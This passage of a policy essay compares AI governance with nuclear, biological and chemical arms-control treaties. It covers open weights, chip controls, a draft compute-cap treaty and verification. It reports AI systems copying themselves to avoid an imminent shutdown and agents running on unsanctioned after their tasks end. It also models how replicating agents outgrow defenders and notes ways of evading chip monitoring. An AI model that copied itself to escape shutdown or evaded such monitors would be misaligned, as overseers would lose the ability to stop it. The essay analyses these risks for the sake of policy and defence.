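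A system that copies itself might be easier to notice than a human thief, who can copy a file once and then keep quiet. The system has to keep finding and entering new machines, and each attempt can be spotted, but only if the owners of those machines are watching.

### Who answers for a copy?

Under the standard nuclear agreement, a state is always responsible for each shipment of material, even if a private company owns it. When a country exports uranium, the agency ends safeguards there on that uranium only after the receiving state has taken responsibility for it.

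Something similar could work for closed models, because a government can license, inspect and punish their developers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. A government that expected to pay for an AI disaster would have a reason to supervise its developers.

Open-weight release breaks this chain of responsibility. People in many countries download the weights, and no government takes charge of each copy the way an importing state does with uranium. The developer's government could still answer for the decision to publish, but it could no longer control what happened to the copies.

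If an AI copies itself, there may be no operator to hold responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a group of agents could keep running without anyone's permission after their job has ended. No single organisation could then order all of them to stop. The paper suggests measures such as capping how many agents can run and how much they can spend, but these have to be in place before the agents escape. After an escape, each government would have authority over the infected machines on its own territory. If one government was unable or unwilling to clean them up, the agents could use those machines to spread again.

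### Proving that a model is gone

South Africa could dismantle its six warheads and let inspectors check the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency can stop safeguarding nuclear material once a reactor has used it up or someone has diluted it until it is no use for nuclear work. A state that disarms still knows how to build a bomb, but it must obtain new material first.

A trained model combines the knowledge and the material in one file. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem. A government might delete every copy it had and still be unable to convince a rival that it had done so.

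Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and judges how reversible each one is. He counts a state's refusal of inspection as reversible because the state can change its mind. He thinks losing track of chips would be difficult to undo, and training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to undo. These are one researcher's judgements, but even if his exact categories are wrong, governments that reach an agreement before anyone trains a dangerous model have to control training. If they reach one afterwards, they have to find every copy and everyone who could run it.

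If a dangerous model were also replicating, the known remedies would be drastic. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even those might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses. But Barnett adds that a system could spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm, in which case nobody would consider such measures.

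### Who can be deterred?

Safeguards are meant to deter cheating as well as detect it. A government that expects inspectors to catch it early has less reason to cheat. The IAEA concedes that nobody can really measure this effect, but assumes that it grows with the chance of detection. Copying a model lowers that chance. Large companies and governments still have a lot to lose from exposure, and an employee who steals weights risks prison, but an anonymous hacker in another country has less to fear.

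Punishment for nuclear violations is also slow. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Iran's case shows that consequences can take decades even when inspectors identify a violation. Punishment that slow would come far too late for a file that anyone can copy in an afternoon.

There is no obvious way to deter an AI system that copies itself. Governments cannot sanction or imprison it. Rehman observes in his Modern War Institute article that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Threatening to shut the system down could even backfire. The Fudan University researchers reported cases in which a system found signs of a coming shutdown and copied itself first. A treaty would therefore have to deter people earlier, when they decide whether to train a model, publish it or pay for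 better security.

### Why machines set the limit

Controlling a scarce input holds up better than the other safeguards when the weapon can be copied. A model's weights stop being scarce once a second person has them, but the chips needed to train and run it remain scarce. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train and only a few to run. Hardware controls can therefore stop people from training new models much more easily than from running existing ones.

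Copying a model supplies its weights but not the chips needed to run it, and some dangerous activities would still need both. For example, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that someone who wanted AI to carry out forbidden research in secret would need the weights of a capable model and also chips that nobody was monitoring.

Hardware also limits a system that spreads by itself. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapted a population model from biology to work out when a group of AI agents would grow. They count only active systems that can help to add more, so a weight file that nobody is running does not count. In the simplest version, each agent makes one attempt to add others in each round:

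growth per round = κq − μ

Here q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the share of existing agents lost each round, for instance because someone finds them and shuts them down. If q is 10%, κ is 2 and μ is 10%, a population of 100 agents gains 20 and loses 10 in a round. The population grows as long as q is above μ/κ, which is 5% in this example.

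This version assumes that there are always more machines to take over. Crawley and Tanaka say that if machines became scarce, κ would have to change with the size of the population. The simplest way to do that is to multiply κ by the share of usable machines that are still free. If there are M usable machines and each agent needs one, growth stops when the number of agents, N, reaches:

N = M × (1 − μ/κq)

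With 10,000 machines and the same figures as before, the population settles at 5,000. If the system copies itself ten times faster, defenders have a tenth of the time to remove agents in each round, so μ falls to about 1% and the population settles at about 9,500. This is less than double because the population, N, can never exceed the number of machines, M, however fast the system copies itself. If the system could use ten times as many machines at the original speed, the population would settle at 50,000.

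The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of M, the number of machines that the system can both reach and run on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) likewise lists the density of computers with suitable chips, and how quickly a worm reaches them, among the factors that would affect its spread on real networks. The most capable models may need specialised equipment, as Air and colleagues point out, so for now they can run on fewer machines than small models can.

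Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that a population of cooperating agents can have a critical size, below which it dies out and above which it grows rapidly, even though no individual agent has become more capable. This can happen because a larger group that works together may be better at breaking into machines than a smaller one. Testing a few agents would not reveal this threshold. Crawley and Tanaka describe their work as a toy theory and do not claim to predict real numbers, but the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, makes their assumption that agents work together plausible.

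If the model is roughly right, governments could limit a replicating system by securing vulnerable machines, which lowers M, and by removing infections quickly, which raises μ. This is closer to ordinary cybersecurity than to anything in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Defenders would need to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but they would not have to find every copy straight away.

### Other objections to the nuclear comparison

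Critics doubted the nuclear comparison long before researchers measured self-replication. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The common criticisms of the comparison it lists are that AI has many uses, software is hard to detect, private companies build it, people disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly.

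Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ. It can supply ideas such as deterrence, warn against past mistakes, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. These are good reasons to study nuclear history but weaker reasons to copy nuclear institutions, which is what the critics mostly object to. Her sample also leaves out work that discusses the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so it probably under-represents people who reject the comparison outright.

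#### AI has too many uses

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Klyman and Piliero give three reasons to drop the nuclear comparison. The first is that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that nuclear technology has a clear line between civilian and military work, while the same AI system could help a scientist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent.

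The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than they suggest. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and some countries have reprocessed spent fuel for civilian reactors, so inspectors spend a lot of time at civilian plants. An AI treaty could also restrict the training of more powerful models and leave existing ones in use, as Barnett proposes, so doctors and businesses would keep the tools they already have.

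Money is the harder problem. Many companies expect to get rich by building better AI, whereas none gets rich by building a nuclear bomb, so a ban would face pressure from inside each country as well as from abroad. Secrecy would reduce the reward for companies, which could not openly sell models they had trained illegally, but not for governments that wanted the models for their armies or intelligence services.

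#### There is no bright line

A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even one old bomb changes how other countries treat it. AI Frontiers argues that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, where what matters is how good a country's technology is. It accepts that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

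If slightly better ordinary AI would bring only a slight advantage, small violations of a treaty on it would matter less. But a treaty against superintelligence would aim for zero, which makes cheating more tempting. Hiding 200 extra warheads would have changed little when New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, but it could be decisive in a world with no nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by letting the strongest countries keep their arsenals.

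#### Private companies are in charge

Governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret and have kept control of them. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Rehman worries that important military technology could develop without a government knowing, which would make arms control harder because each side needs to know what it has before it can bargain.

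This is a real difference, but governments already regulate private companies that run nuclear plants, and safeguards agreements hold the state responsible for them. The number of companies matters more than who owns them. Thousands of people can modify an open-weight model, but few organisations can afford the data centres needed to train a new frontier model. A government that wanted to supervise frontier training would therefore have fairly few sites to visit.

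Inspecting data centres would be awkward because they may hold military secrets and the files of many unrelated customers. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But they had decades of practice in watching each other's missiles, and the United States and China have no comparable experience with AI training.

#### People disagree about the danger

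After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody could doubt what nuclear weapons did. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, and that talk of catastrophe was distracting from existing harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Evidence that AI can carry out serious cyberattacks has grown considerably since then, but it does not prove that AI could end humanity, and governments still disagree about how likely that is.

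But shared evidence was not enough to produce a nuclear treaty quickly. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. According to research described by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in stopping further spread. Agreement about the danger may be necessary for an AI treaty, but a country that expected to be locked into second place could agree about the danger and still refuse to sign.

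#### AI moves too fast

McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. Supporters of an AI agency can reply that the nuclear regime also began weak and improved. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours international oversight on the nuclear model, notes that the inspection agency existed for 11 years before the treaty strengthened its role. But some gaps lasted much longer. From 1974, a standard protocol let states with very little nuclear material avoid most inspections, and the agency's board did not formally recognise this as a weakness until 2005.

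Starting with weak safeguards and strengthening them later works less well for something that people can copy. The nuclear regime could start slowly because its early failures were limited and sometimes reversible. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s, but UN teams dismantled it in the 1990s. If a new AI agency missed the release of a dangerous model in its first year, stronger rules ten years later would not undo the release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly contrasts the decades that nuclear institutions needed with the speed of AI progress.

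A second reply is that a treaty might only need to provide time, for example to improve safety research or computer security. Training still takes very large data centres, and relatively few of them hold most of the world's AI chips, measured by performance. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that range from 3 to 60 times less each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, and at the fastest, fewer than 30 in two years. His plan would therefore restrict some AI research as well as training, though limits on research may be harder to enforce than limits on training.

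Delay would also do little about models that people can already download. AI Frontiers argues that controlling the frontier achieves less if open-weight models slightly behind it are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. This is a fair objection to a treaty meant to prevent everyday misuse, but a weaker one to a treaty meant to stop the development of AI much more dangerous than today's models.

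#### What the critics would do instead

AI Frontiers prefers existing regulators and international standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis also favour something like the FDA, with staged launches and audits, and an international scientific panel. Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into rules of behaviour. They point to the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited dangerous manoeuvres without limiting ships. They suggest a similar deal could require countries to report AI accidents or the start of large training runs.

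These ideas would be easier to negotiate than a nuclear-style treaty, and most would be useful with or without one. They rely on a company or government that controls the AI and can change how it behaves. They would help before a system began to copy itself, by making developers test for that ability and report accidents. Once copies were running without an operator, regulators would have nobody to give orders to.

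## Can controls on chips replace controls on uranium?

Controls on chips could make it very hard to train a new frontier model in secret, much as controls on uranium make it hard to build a bomb in secret. Chip controls would do far less about models that people can already copy, because running a model takes few chips. They would also weaken as researchers learned to train models with less compute, so the most detailed proposal would restrict research as well.

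*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out that proposal as a draft treaty of 15 articles, with the United States and China in charge. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the 2025 draft is easier to test because it gives exact limits.

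The treaty's drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI staff also wrote two long surveys of ways to verify such a treaty. The people assessing whether the treaty could work therefore also want it, though they are frank about several of its weaknesses.

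### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Very few companies can make the chips that train a frontier model. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the advanced processors inside them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories making cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20.

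Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before any cooling. A site like that needs heavy power lines and gives off a lot of heat, and satellites can detect both.

A few dozen AI chips are hard to detect because, unlike uranium, they leave no telltale particles, and from a distance they look much like other computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, despite US export controls.

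Inspectors can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is and judge what it could be used for, but an AI chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering a customer's question. A treaty would therefore have to check what chips are doing as well as where they are.

Taiwan would complicate any treaty, because it makes most of the chips but few governments recognise it as a state. It is also outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

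### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft limits the compute that goes into training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The limits are:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
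- For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, by the usual rule of thumb, so a model with 10 billion weights would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need 120 times the limit. The ban would also cover a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was near the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly because nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous, and partly to leave a margin for improvements in training methods.

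A developer seeking approval for a medium-sized training run would first submit all its code and training data, with an estimate of the compute needed. Inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. During training, they could ask for copies of the unfinished model, and the treaty's technical body could order the developer to stop if the model showed worrying abilities.

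The draft also covers any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory count too. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by very fast links, or work together over a network. Owners could keep their chips, but only in declared facilities open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to register every covered cluster. They would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

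Inspectors would track new chips from the making of the processor and memory through to installation, and a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to non-members. This resembles the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Finally, the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
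- ways to train a model across scattered sites, or to get around the compute limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The treaty's technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. That line would be hard to draw, since a cheaper way to train a medical model might also work for any other model.

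### Finding the chips

A smaller cluster takes longer to find, but it also takes longer to do anything forbidden. Scher and colleagues worked out both times, assuming that the chips run low-precision arithmetic at half their theoretical speed.

| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities expect to have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
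| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The last column conflicts with the draft's deadline. Article V gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but according to the appendix on finding chips, the smallest ones could take up to two years to find. A cluster of 50 H100s could reach the banned level in about eight months, well within those two years.

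The search would begin with owners declaring their chips. Governments would then compare those declarations with sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and server makers such as Dell to find chips that were bought but not declared. Satellite images and electricity data would help find the largest sites. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use enough power to disguise a data centre. For small clusters, the authorities would rely more on whistleblowers, undercover operations and offers to buy the chips. All these methods exist today, but most depend on a government searching its own territory honestly.

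A data centre is harder to find if a government is trying to hide it, and MIRI's researchers differ in how confident they are of finding one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful a year earlier. They thought searching for secret sites might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but warned against relying on it. They preferred to track each chip from the factory onwards, partly because several hidden sites might train one model together.

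Cameras, seals and regular visits could confirm that registered chips stay where they are. A less intrusive method would have each chip report its own location. Servers at known places would send the chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was nearby. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but an owner who extracted the key could have another machine answer instead. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress and still expected it to take two to five years.

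### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, such as running an existing model. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to do this.

The simplest control is to restrict the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange data about how to adjust the weights, far more than is needed to send text answers to customers. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but slow the group's connection to everything else. This requires physical access but only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never have to see the owner's code.

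Limiting data exchange between groups of chips would work better against a huge training run than against one just over the draft's limit. At the speeds in the table, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without exchanging any data with other groups. Inspectors would need to require smaller groups or use a second method. Better techniques for training over slow connections would also make the measure ineffective, which is one reason the draft restricts research on them.

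A second method resembles nuclear accounting. The operator keeps a record of every job its chips perform, and inspectors rerun a sample to check that the record is true. They then work out how much chip time they cannot explain. A site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 700,000 of them:

compute unaccounted for = 720,000 − 700,000 = 20,000 chip-hours

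At the speeds in the table, 20,000 chip-hours are about 7 × 10²² FLOP. That is too little for a banned run but seven times the level that requires approval, and 14 months at that rate would add up to a banned run. As with plutonium, a small error at a large plant can hide a significant quantity. The method also needs a computer that both governments trust with their secrets, which nobody has built.

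Inspectors could also measure power use and other outward signs, which differ between training a model and running one. This would protect the owner's secrets, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it would work against a government determined to disguise its activity.

The most ambitious method would put a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, and inspectors could check that these matched the job the owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Each side would still have to make sure the other had not secretly built in a way to bypass it.

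Progress seems to have been slow. In June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* still listed checks on chip use among the methods that need substantial research before anyone can rely on them. The draft treaty's crude fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately monitor and keep checking that they stay off. A treaty could therefore start before the technology is ready, but companies and their customers would lose the use of those chips in the meantime.

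### Checking the research

Research would be harder to police than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible methods, and most of the ones governments could use immediately involve people. Inspectors could interview researchers, intelligence agencies could look for secret projects, and companies could require several employees to sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The US securities regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

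Other methods need more work. An AI system could read a company's code and flag forbidden research without showing the code to foreign inspectors, but both sides would have to be sure that nobody could fool it. Software could also scan what people ask AI models to do, though users might disguise their requests.

The main difficulty is that useful research can require few chips. The paper cites Peter Barnett's earlier finding that developers created roughly half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft doesn't require a cluster to be registered until it reaches twice that size. A small team could therefore find a way to train models with far less computing power and never own enough chips to appear on the register.

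Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a large cluster to test them. If inspectors review the code for every substantial training run on registered chips, they may spot a technique that nobody could have developed legally. But they would miss a technique used only in a secret data centre.

Frontier research also depends on relatively few people, probably tens of thousands at most, which helps the treaty. Governments could stay in touch with many of them, and most would probably obey the law. This advantage would shrink as AI systems took over the research. The paper predicts that they will be doing much or perhaps all of it by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need hardly any experts, which is why the paper identifies hidden data centres as the hardest problem.

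The same methods could also help a government spy on scientists or suppress legitimate work. The paper acknowledges this danger, which is a serious objection to a treaty that would ask the Chinese and American governments to monitor researchers for years.

### How quickly a threshold wears out

A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴. The treaty has a tenfold margin. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, it will be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two, and soon afterwards a legal run will be enough. The general formula is:

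years until the margin is gone = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly fall)

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | A tenfold margin lasts | A hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The second margin matters because the draft's threshold for banning a run is a hundred times higher than its threshold for requiring approval. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match today's largest legal run without approval after about four years.

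Nobody knows the true rate. Scher and colleagues use threefold, the historical average for language models. Sixfold is a faster case for comparison, and the estimates Barnett collected range from threefold to sixtyfold. Averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would use up most of a tenfold margin at once, and at the threefold rate the rest would last less than four months.

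The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the limits. Its director could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. A tenfold improvement in training methods would also require lowering the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 H100s to fewer than two. After a few more years of progress, the limit would have to cover ordinary home computers, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

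This is why the draft restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would make a tenfold margin last 21 years instead of 2.1. The paper calls this guess speculative, and progress might not slow in proportion, especially if AI systems were doing the work. But the difference is so large that the treaty's useful life depends more on its research rules than on the exact number of chips or FLOP it allows.

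### Where copying gets past chip controls

Chip controls work best against the training of new frontier models. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered, would need about 240 years to train the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. Better training methods would shorten that time, but anyone in a hurry would still need many more chips and would be easier to find. Countries outside the treaty might also struggle to get the chips. MIRI argues that the treaty could work without every country, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

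Chip controls are much weaker against models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them had published weights. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people from using these models. Under the draft, nobody would have to register a cluster of sixteen H100s. Such a cluster has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a complete copy of the largest open-weight models, which take up about one terabyte.

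The draft would limit how much people could alter such models, but it would not cover small changes. Someone could train a trillion-weight model on more than a billion extra tokens and stay below 10²² FLOP. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests should take far fewer tokens.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, would also be hard to stop. Large distillation runs would need approval, and inspectors could search the data for AI-written text. But a developer could train a model of 9 billion weights on 180 billion tokens from a stronger model and stay just under 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this in about a week. To prevent it, the company running the stronger model would have to notice someone collecting its answers in bulk, which nobody can do if the model's weights are public.

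Chip controls would offer some protection against a large model that copied itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests making registered chips run only approved models, which would keep unauthorised copies off the most powerful machines. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record. Even if the controls worked, the model could still use smaller clusters.

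Chip controls can hardly reach household devices. Anthropic estimates that a botnet the size of Kimwolf would match at most about 40 H100s, two and a half times the draft's limit for an unregistered cluster. The botnet might even count as a cluster under the draft, since its devices would be working together over a network, but it would have no owner to register it and no building to inspect.

The botnet could also be dangerous without breaking the limits on training. Even in ideal conditions, 40 H100s would take almost ten months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and home internet connections would make training slower. The danger comes from the copies of a model it could run, and the draft lets people run existing models. Inspectors could test new small models for the ability to replicate before approving their training or release, but that would not affect models already in circulation. Counting chips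 would not help either. It takes about 45,000 of these devices to match one H100, so a register that covered them would have to include almost every computer in the world.

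## Is the biological weapons treaty a better model?

The Biological Weapons Convention is a better guide than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to wording a ban on something that reproduces, because it bans hostile purposes instead of trying to count germs. It is a poor guide to enforcing such a ban, though. It provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it from the start.

### A ban without a list

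Counting a stock of bacteria tells an inspector little, because a tiny sample can become a large stock overnight. If the bacteria double every half hour and have enough nutrients, ten hours allow 20 doublings:

1 milligram × 2²⁰ ≈ 1 kilogram

A thief therefore needs only a trace, too little for a laboratory to notice missing. Equipment limits growth in both cases, since bacteria need fermenters and models need chips. But fermenters are common, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the same one can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. AI is harder to contain than germs in one respect, because a copied model works as soon as someone runs it, whereas turning a culture into a weapon takes further skill.

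The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as medicine or protection. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The convention doesn't list forbidden organisms or set a limit in grams. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could not justify keeping a tonne.

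Genetic engineering had barely begun in 1972, but this wording covers engineered germs and would also cover a virus designed by AI. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) calls the definition resilient and recommends keeping it. The paper identifies the treaty's critical weakness as the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of verification.

### Half a century without inspectors

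A member of the treaty that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three official custodians, with the United States and Britain. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the secret Soviet Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. The programme produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

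In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to send anyone to look. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause only in 1992. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The rest of the Soviet biological weapons programme became known mainly through two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

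Wasil and colleagues blame the treaty's failure on its lack of verification and its reliance on what governments chose to report. (Peter Barnett, a co-author, has since joined MIRI.) They are probably right about Sverdlovsk, where a prompt visit could have tested the Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the anthrax outbreak. Routine inspections might not have exposed the whole programme, though, since nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret sites.

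Members have been trying to fill the gap ever since. In 1987 they began exchanging annual reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks. In 1994 they set up a group to draft proposals, "including possible verification measures", for a legally binding agreement, according to slides from the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023). The United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001.

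Wasil and colleagues report two American objections to inspections: they might expose companies' secrets, and they might still miss cheating at sites that nobody had to declare. Daley adds disputes over biodefence and export controls. In a comment on *Lessons for AI governance*, a reader points out that the new Bush administration was abandoning several other agreements at the time, including the Kyoto climate protocol. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that biology is impossible to inspect.

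The current attempt began in 2022, when members created a working group on strengthening the convention. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that procedural deadlock stopped the group from adopting a final report in 2025. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

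By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). None of the text is binding unless delegates accept the whole document. They had five working days left, on 7–11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

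Even if members adopted the draft, it would not bring inspectors soon. It would create a scientific advisory body, a body to help members cooperate, and another working group to discuss compliance and verification. In an earlier report, CBW Events hoped that substantive negotiations would follow the review conference after next, which is due in 2032, 57 years after the treaty took effect.

The convention has still had some value. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many people feared. But the weapons' practical drawbacks also discouraged countries from building them, and the two effects are hard to separate.

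### Chemical weapons and smallpox

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their purpose and backs the ban with inspections. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted use and the type and quantity fit that use. It also lists chemicals of particular concern, requires governments to declare certain factories, and gives inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) access to them. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's 41-member council can stop the inspection.

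Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared stockpiles of more than 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that all of them had been destroyed. Chemicals do not reproduce, so the treaty is a better model for controlling AI chips than for controlling model weights, which can be copied. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biology, because they are visible like silos but mix permitted and forbidden work, as biology does.

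The inspectors have had less success with governments determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected the country with vetoes in the Security Council. Syria began to cooperate properly only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. By October 2026, Syria had regained its rights, and 42 munitions had been destroyed that August, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

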